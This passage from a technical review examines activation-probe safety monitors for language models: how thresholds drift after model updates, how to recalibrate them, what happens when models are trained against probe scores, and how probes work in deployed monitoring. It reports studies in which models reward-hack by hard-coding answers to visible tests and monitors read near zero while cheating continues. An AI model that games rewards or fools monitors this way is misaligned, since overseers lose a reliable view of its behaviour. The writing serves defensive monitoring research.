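| Subtract 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

After the shift of 0.5 alone, the old threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and 3.4% of harmless scores exceed it. With the stretch as well, the distance falls to (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1, or 1.66 standard deviations, and 4.8% of harmless scores exceed the threshold.

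The false-positive rate grows by the largest factor at strict thresholds, because the curve falls fastest, in proportion to its height, far out in its tail. The shift and stretch together multiply the rate by 3.0 if the original target was 5%, by 4.8 if it was 1%, and by 9.3 if it was 0.1%.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured how far old thresholds miss their target after 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They ran 18 tests, because they tested two of the updates on two datasets. For each test, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set a threshold that flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the updated model. The result depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold, so they averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

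The table gives the new false-positive rate as a multiple of the old one. The first nine rows are from the study's first phase, and the other nine are from its second.

| Update | Dataset | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 0.713 → 0.894 | −0.004 |
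| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 0.420 → 0.541 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 0.696 → 0.798 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 0.411 → 0.535 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 0.380 → 0.570 | +0.004 |
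| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | Aegis | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | WildGuardMix | 1.0 | 0.743 → 0.697 | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 0.732 → 0.741 | −0.001 |
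| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.8 | 0.825 → 0.778 | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 0.828 → 0.814 | 0.000 |

False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase tests. In the second phase, they doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, in the table's first row, is the Mistral increase mentioned earlier, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's 17.4 is higher than the ratio of those two rates because it averages the ratios from the individual splits. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058, so none of the probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria, which are an AUROC drop of 0.05 or a value below 0.70.

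In all ten tests where false alarms doubled, recall also rose, as in the example where every score increased. The probe had become more sensitive than the developer intended.

The Mistral-7B-Instruct update had the opposite effect. False alarms fell by about 95%, but recall also fell, from 0.738 to 0.365. This failure is harder to notice, because a reviewer would soon complain about fifteen times as many false alarms but might assume that fewer alarms meant less unsafe behaviour. This is only one case, and the release also changed how the model encodes token positions, so the new weights may not be the whole cause.

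Some of the smaller ratios are uncertain. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so even the old model's false-alarm rate can miss the target by chance. Shire and Kim checked whether the updated model's rate missed by clearly more than the old one's. Among the seven updates tested with Aegis, this was true only for Mistral and Gemma at the 1% target, but for every update except Qwen2.5 at 5%.

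A looser false-alarm target is therefore not clearly safer. At the 5% target, false alarms doubled in only five of the 18 tests, but the same proportional increase adds more alarms than it would at 1%. The update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 multiplied false alarms by 3.2 at the 1% target, adding about 2 per 100 harmless prompts, and by 1.8 at the 5% target, adding about 4.

Differences in hardware and the use of a linear probe seem unlikely to explain the changes. Running one Mistral model on a different type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. False alarms at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase tests with a small neural network at the same layers, and in eight with the linear probe.

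### Which updates move the threshold

Turning a base model into a chat model usually changed the false-alarm rate a lot, while later training stages changed it little. OLMo-2's developers released every stage, so the effect can be traced within one model. False alarms rose 5.9-fold at supervised fine-tuning, then by about 5% at DPO and 6% at the final stage. In Tulu-3, a chat version of Llama-3.1, DPO lowered them by about a fifth and the final stage by a tenth. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 study that Shire and Kim summarize, found the same pattern in OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

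New releases of the same kind of model were less predictable. A probe fitted to the base version of Llama-3 raised three times as many false alarms on Llama-3.1. This increase could not be predicted from the version number or from a common measure of how similar two models' activations are, which was at least 0.993 at every layer (1 means identical).

Shire and Kim compared safety training with general training by fine-tuning the Mistral-7B base model with LoRA on three datasets, using the same settings and number of examples for each. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, while PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless contain safety data. The table gives the false-positive rate at the worst layer as a multiple of the 1% target, and the change in recall at the layer the developer would have chosen.

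| Training data | Worst layer, 25 steps | Worst layer, 100 steps | Recall, 25 steps | Recall, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.6 | 1.4 | +4 points | +3 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.3 | 10.5 | +27 points | +11 points |
| HH-harmless | 34.3 | 12.3 | +38 points | +22 points |

Safety training did far more damage, and 25 steps, or about 400 examples, were enough to cause it. Further training did not make it worse. The HH-harmless figures are less trustworthy because some of the conversations in that dataset contained prompts from the evaluation data, but PKU-SafeRLHF had no such overlap. Each figure comes from a single training run on one model.

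The direction of the movement explains much of the difference. The average score changes by ‖w‖‖d‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the movement d and the probe's weights w. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless prompts had moved 51 units at about 88° to the probe's direction, or about 2.1 units along it. After Alpaca, they had moved 29 units, but almost exactly at right angles to the probe's direction, or about −0.04 units along it. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. That would make sense if the training makes a model more wary in general, but they did not test the cause.

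### The prompt format changes too

The difference between eight of nine and three of nine can't be attributed to the kind of update, because the two phases of the study also differed in other ways. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave both models the bare prompt, even though instruct models normally receive it inside a chat template. In the second phase, the chat models got their usual template, and the probe averaged only over the user's message. Most first-phase tests used Aegis, while all second-phase tests used WildGuardMix. The first-phase updates also predate the study's written selection rules.

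The same problem affects the largest increase in the second phase. OLMo-2's base model received plain text and its fine-tuned successor received text in a chat template, so the 5.9-fold rise combines the effects of new weights and a new format. The default system prompt also changed in the Llama and Qwen chat releases.

Depending on which token the probe reads, a model update can lead to missed requests rather than false alarms. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes on the last token of the formatted prompt. No update doubled the false alarms, and the Mistral, Llama and Qwen chat releases each cut them by more than half. For OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, the ratio of false alarms after the update to those before it was 0.5, compared with 5.9 for the original probes. Shire and Kim also chose the layers afresh for this version, so the token may not explain all of the difference.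 But Cao and colleagues saw a similar pattern after ordinary fine-tuning, when old thresholds at the last marker token missed many harmful requests. A developer whose probe reads the last token may have more reason to worry about missed requests than about false alarms.

### A steady average can hide a change

An update can change a probe's false-positive rate by different amounts on different kinds of harmless prompts. Moving from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised false alarms on WildGuardMix by 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In Mistral's update from base to instruct, the share of these prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5% to 48%.

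*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar effect in reasoning models made by distillation, which means fine-tuning a base model on reasoning written by a stronger model. Probes from four base models kept nearly the same AUROC on XSTest when applied to the distilled versions, with changes between −0.011 and +0.010. On OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, the probes flagged 29 to 42% on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. The probes used the default threshold of zero, which was not chosen to meet a target rate, so these figures show that the rate changed but not that it missed a target.

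The study also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated. Distillation rotated it by 30 to 35°, yet the probes still ranked prompts well. A large rotation therefore doesn't prove that a probe has failed, and near-identical activations, like those of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, don't prove that a threshold still works.

### A mean and a standard deviation explain most of it

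Shire and Kim tested whether real updates behave like the bell-curve example. Their two-moment model, named after the mean and the spread, takes each harmless prompt's old score s and replaces it with

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. It then counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. In the example, a prompt at 1.8 moves to 0.5 + 1.8 × 1.1, or 2.48, and becomes a false alarm.

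The table shows how often the model's predicted ratio of false-positive rates was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. Each layer of each test counts as one case, and a case "moved" if its false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The comparison in the last column uses only the change in the mean.

| Cases | Mean and spread | Mean only |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, the 120 that moved | 86% | 27% |
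| Second phase, all 63 | 90% | 73% |
| Second phase, the 22 that moved | 77% | 41% |

The stretch clearly matters, because a developer who corrected only for the average shift would still have the wrong threshold in most of the cases that need correcting. Shire and Kim wrote down their prediction for the 63 second-phase cases before they had any of those scores, which makes that result more convincing. The 77% comes from a harder test, however, since a model that predicts no change will be right whenever nothing changes.

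The two-moment model estimates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from those same prompts' scores after the update. A developer can therefore use it to explain a change, but not to predict what an update will do before the updated model exists.

### Checking a threshold without new labels

The same idea gives a quick check. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model, and computes

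G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. G estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate has become. In the example it is 4.8% / 1.0%, or 4.8. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of first-phase test and layer. In about 103 of them, the false-positive rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or halved.

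| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 92% | 90% |
| Counting alarms on the stored prompts | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC check flagged two cases and missed about a hundred. It is a reasonable test for the damage Duan studied, where the ranking gets worse, but it is almost no use for checking the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, is too sensitive. It flags almost any change in the distribution, including many that leave the false-positive rate unchanged.

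Counting alarms worked about as well as the formula with 1,000 stored prompts. With 200, a 1% threshold leaves only about two alarms to count, and the formula did better because it uses every score.

The 92% is an average over updates that were mostly easy to judge. For Qwen2.5, where few layers were damaged, G flagged only about a third of the damaged layers. The 156 cases also come from just seven updates, so they are weaker evidence about new models than 156 independent cases would be.

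### Setting the threshold again

To correct a wrong false-positive rate, the developer scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. In the example, this is 0.5 + 1.1 × 2.33, or 3.06. In all nine first-phase tests, the new threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The developer needs the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the updated model.

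The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic that the developer wants the guarantee to cover. *The Base Case* found that setting the threshold on harmless text from a different source left the false-alarm rate off target. Even without a model update, a threshold can miss its target on new cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the probe. Thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks.

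The number of stored prompts matters as well. Suppose a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If more than a share α of all harmless cases would in fact reach it, the chance that none of the m did so is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Gao calculates that at least 59 cases are needed for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. These minimums allow no false alarms in the stored set, so the threshold may be so high that the probe catches very little. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate typically differs from the target by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction by chance.

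Developers without stored prompts could use live traffic to reset the threshold. One method is to choose a threshold that keeps the share of traffic raising an alarm the same as before the update. Shire and Kim found that this works if the share of harmful prompts also stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in their Aegis tests, harmful prompts took up most of the allowed alarms, which pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and recall dropped to 21–23%.

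Another method recalculates the mean and standard deviation used to rescale each entry of the activation. The original values came from training data that was half harmful. When they were recalculated on a similar mix, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they were recalculated on ordinary traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was 4.7 to 24 times its target, usually higher than with no repair. The mean of mostly harmless traffic lies on the harmless side of the original mean, so subtracting it makes every prompt score as more harmful.

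### Why realignment is not enough

Duan's realignment translates the updated model's activations into the old model's coordinates. It restored the ranking of every damaged probe for which it was needed. Shire and Kim tested whether it also makes the old threshold valid again. They fitted the translation on the stored harmless prompts in two ways and counted how often the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5.

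| Updates | Regression with a penalty on large entries | Rotation or reflection only |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

AUROC was within Duan's limits in every case, both before and after realignment. These probes had no ranking problem to fix, so the experiment does not show that realignment is useless for probes that have one.

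A translation can rank prompts correctly and still get the scale wrong. A rotation preserves lengths, so it cannot undo a stretch. The regression's predictions usually vary less than the values they are meant to reproduce, and a small error in the spread matters a great deal at a 1% threshold. Shire and Kim tested that explanation, with mixed results. Whatever the cause, a developer who realigns a probe should still measure the false-positive rate afterwards and adjust the threshold if necessary.

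### Recall needs harmful prompts

Developers cannot measure how many harmful prompts a probe still catches by testing it only on harmless ones. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to every harmless score, and the developer raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83. With the same harmless scores, recall stays at 75% if the harmful scores also rose by 0.5, but falls to 57% if they did not change.

After Mistral's base-to-instruct update, recall on Aegis at the old threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, but only because the probe flagged far more inputs, both safe and unsafe. Once Shire and Kim brought false alarms back to 1%, recall was 35.1%, slightly below its original level. On WildGuardMix, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other first-phase tests, recall after the repair was close to its original level or higher.

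Losses can be larger when the update damages the probe's ranking of prompts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each. Frozen probes for harmful prompts then had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, and at the old threshold their accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 cases. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

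A new threshold corrects a shift in scores much better than it corrects a weakened signal. To tell the two apart, Varshney suggests plotting each prompt's new score against its old one and fitting a line. A pure shift gives a slope of 1 and a constant offset. The plot shows how the scores changed, but developers still need to know which prompts are harmful to calculate the change in recall.

The developer can reuse old labelled prompts for this, since an update doesn't change whether a request is harmful. Even a small set will reveal a large drop in recall. With 50 harmful prompts, the Mistral-7B-Instruct update would reduce alarms from about 37 to 18. A fall in recall from 39.6% to 35.1% would reduce alarms from about 20 to 18, which is too small a difference to rely on.

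## Training a model on the probe's own score

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a probe's accuracy as a side effect. Developers can also train a model directly on the probe's score, so that the model learns to produce less of what the probe detects. This is appealing when the property is expensive to judge or, like honesty, hard to judge from the text alone. But the probe is then no longer an independent check on the model.

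### The combined objective

The simplest version adds the probe's score to the loss that training minimizes:

L = L_task + λ × p(h)

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss, h is the activation, p(h) is the probability of the unwanted property according to the probe, and λ is the weight given to p(h). Suppose the task loss is 2.10 and p(h) is 0.80. With λ = 1, the total loss is 2.90. An update that raises the task loss to 2.15 but lowers p(h) to 0.20 reduces the total to 2.35, so training favours it. With λ = 0.05, the same update would raise the total from 2.14 to 2.16. In reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts λp(h) from the reward instead of adding it to the loss.

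The training objective includes the probe's score but no measure of behaviour, so training rewards a lower score whether or not the model's answers improve. Training against a probe can therefore produce harmful behaviour that the probe misses.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used this loss while training Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, on 10,000 toxic online comments. Before training, 22% of the model's replies to such comments were toxic. That rose to 38% after ordinary training and to 35% after training with the probe term (λ = 1). The test used only 100 prompts, so the difference of three replies could easily be chance.

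### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests whether refitting the probe while the model trains helps. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. At each of up to 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and a probe at layer 19 gave every token of the answers a score z. The loss was the average of max(0, 1 + z), plus a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Tokens scoring above −1 therefore increased the loss, with higher scores increasing it more. The training included no examples of refusals.

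The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe stays as it was before training.
- A continuously updated probe trains a little further after each step, using the current model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers.
- A retrained probe starts from scratch after each step.

The table shows the results for a single linear probe, with Mistral first and Llama second. Harmfulness is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the answers to 40 harmful requests. Ability is the average score on tests of general knowledge, maths and instruction following. The last column gives the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted after training.

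| Probe during training | Harmfulness | Ability | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.90 |

When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on a separate set of 100 requests stayed above 0.40. Updating or retraining the probe reduced harmfulness much further. Neither method was consistently better, so whether the probe is refitted seems to matter more than how it is refitted.

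For each model, the researchers chose the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of its original ability, so the ability figures look better than they would for an arbitrary stopping point. The new probes' AUROC is a poor indicator of whether training worked, because it is about the same for the models that stayed harmful as for those that improved. The researchers tested these probes on stored answers from a public dataset, so the scores show that the model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, which is useful for monitoring, but they don't show what the model itself will write.

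Some of the safer answers were not useful either. The selected models trained on updated probes gave explicit refusals in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model defined a "bomb" as an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were empty or repetitive, particularly those from Mistral. The probe penalized harmful content but gave the model no example of a good response.

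The safety gains were also fragile. The researchers fine-tuned several of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in a model that had trained on 16 updated probes at once, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary refusal training.

Training for honesty produced more coherent answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on updated deception probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model made up stories of whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a probe-trained version objected that the animal was real.

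New deception probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on data like their training examples, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. A probe for the original model reached only 0.73 on MASK, so training the model did not cause most of that gap.

### A reward computed on a frozen copy

Another option is to score answers with a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and a probe on the copy's activations supplies the reward. A given answer always gets the same score, so the model in training can get a higher reward only by writing something different.

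*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to teach Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its doubtful factual claims. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. The rest came from detecting doubtful claims as the model wrote and having it revise them. Computing rewards with probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search. The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, although Prasad and colleagues warn that longer optimization might change this.

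Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, applied the idea to harmful answers, using the same two starting models as the study of updated probes. They scored each token along the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. The training penalty for token t also included the scores of the tokens after it:

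G_t = z_t + γz_{t+1} + γ²z_{t+2} + …

where γ is less than 1, so later tokens count for less. A harmless-looking word that leads into a harmful passage therefore also lowers the reward.

The table compares this reward with the earlier method, in which a continuously updated probe supplies a loss and training can directly adjust the activations the probe reads. Mistral is again first and Llama second. The safe prompts come from XSTest, and the last column gives results for the original probe without refitting.

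| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, new set | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.71 | 98% / 98% | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Loss from an updated probe | 0.16 / 0.19 | 98% / 90% | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.01 | 80% / 86% | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The reward almost eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe nearly as accurate as before, but the models refused more safe prompts. Fel and colleagues measured refusal rates of 14–20% on the same prompts they had used to choose which version of each model to report, and they required that version to answer at least 80% of them. On safe prompts not used for that choice, the Mistral model left 33% unanswered, up from 9% before training.

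Something other than freezing the copy may have protected the probe. When Fel and colleagues computed the reward on the current model's activations, without letting training adjust those activations directly, the original probe's AUROC was also 0.84 to 0.85. In a separate comparison, adding a loss that did adjust them directly lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86 after training with such a loss, so the activations still contained information about harmfulness. These harmfulness results come from one training run per setting.

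The same study also tested subtracting a probe score from an ordinary task reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. With the task reward alone, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting the probe score nearly eliminated this behaviour, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, which were not used in training.

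The original probe's balanced accuracy on the arithmetic task fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, even in runs where training could not adjust the activations directly. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the drop may come from scores shifting relative to that threshold. The harmfulness experiment reports only AUROC for the original probe, so it is unclear whether its old alarm threshold would still have worked.

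Longer training on harmfulness also made the answers worse. They turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

### When a monitor reads zero

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, compared monitor readings with a separate test of behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing code that worked only for that test. For example, if the test asked for the square of 3, a program that always returned 9 would pass. Zhou and Tao counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

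In each training run, the researchers penalized the model using one of three monitors, all of which had detected cheating moderately well in stored examples. The first was an activation probe. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because it tended to settle on cheating programs early. One cut the reasoning short at five points and the other at a single point, and both sampled answers from there. The researchers did three runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

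| Monitor | AUROC before training | Reading after training | Programs that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.775 | about 0.000000001 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answer, five cuts | 0.751 | median 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answer, one cut | 0.732 | median 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

Without a monitor, 98% of programs cheated. The two early-answer monitors had a median reading of zero in all six runs, whether the model cheated 9% or 94% of the time. Only the hidden tests distinguished these outcomes. The average reading was no better a guide, and for the monitor with one cut, it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

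The activation probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program but, during training, applied it to a token after an added question about whether the model had been truthful. Its score at that token was almost exactly zero from the first recorded step. The main result therefore comes from monitors that do not read activations, and the experiment does not show how a working probe would have performed. Comparing the probe's scores on honest and cheating programs at the new token before training would have exposed the problem.

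In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times per set-up on coding problems with a similar loophole. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes and were 70% or 90% accurate worked as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training.

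Wong and colleagues also tried discarding the answers that a probe flagged instead of penalizing them. This kept the probe's scores from drifting, but some cheating remained. On medical questions, where the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, they combined this method with a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier problems. Such agreement fell by 22 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while performance fell by about one point. The same changes reduced invented facts in biographies by only 9 points. No method in the study eliminated the unwanted behaviour without reducing performance.

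### What to measure after training

A developer who trains a model on a probe's score needs three further measurements. The first is the model's behaviour, judged without its activations, for example with hidden tests or by reviewing its answers. The second is the accuracy of a held-out probe, which the developer fits on separate data before training and never uses in the objective. The third is the accuracy of a probe refitted after training.

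Wehner and Fritz took all three measurements in another experiment. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they used either a text classifier or one or more probes to pick the least and most toxic. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the less toxic reply. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | Held-out probes' AUROC | Refitted probes' AUROC |
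|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probe accuracy fell most when training did not use a probe, so these checks are also useful after ordinary preference training. But each method was run only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the ranking of the methods could change in a larger test.

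If the held-out probe does badly but the refitted one does well, the developer can replace the old probe, as after ordinary fine-tuning. When the trained model rarely produces harmful answers, the developer can use stored ones as labelled examples for refitting, but needs new answers from the trained model to tell whether its behaviour has improved.

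## Probes in deployed monitoring systems

Companies that serve chat models to the public use probes mainly because probes reuse activations the model already computes, and so need little enough extra computation to run on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

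A probe saves computation only if it reads activations from the model already running. A developer who has to replay conversations through another model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemini's reports, must also do all the computation needed to run that model.

### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares probes with language models on the task of detecting conversations whose text indicates that a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

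All the training data came from GPT-4o. When the team asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They discarded examples with middling stakes and those whose label a word-counting classifier could guess from words such as "trivial".

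McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six other collections, five of them written by people, including medical records, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had an average AUROC close to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the computation. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

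Real traffic would probably be harder for both. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the team removed the ambiguous ones. Recall can also be much lower on a single collection, as Bajwa and Poesio found with real conversations.

A few labelled examples from deployment can help a probe a lot. Adding 32 of them to the synthetic data improved AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

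McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to the language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. For the same amount of computation, the cascade performed better than either method alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe.

The median is a sensible dividing line only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is harmless, and this rule would send the language model requests that are easy to classify. A live system needs to route requests by their actual scores.

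### A cyber-misuse monitor for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. These are hard to distinguish from legitimate security questions, such as how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and on multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including very long prompts made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

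To choose a threshold and compare methods, they combined the error rates eᵢ on the different datasets into a weighted average:

error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Ordinary traffic gets the largest weight because it is by far the most common.

#### Why long inputs defeat an average

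A mean over 900,000 tokens hardly changes when ten of them are harmful. Attention pooling gives important tokens more weight, but in a long prompt the harmless tokens can still outweigh them. If each of ten harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the ten together receive 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.1% in a prompt of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues tried two replacements. Both first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a vector yⱼ. The MultiMax probe then takes the highest score that any token reaches on each of several trained directions v₁, …, v_H, called heads, and adds them up:

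score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Like any maximum, this score is prone to false alarms on long inputs. The second design therefore takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is

v̄ₜ = (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

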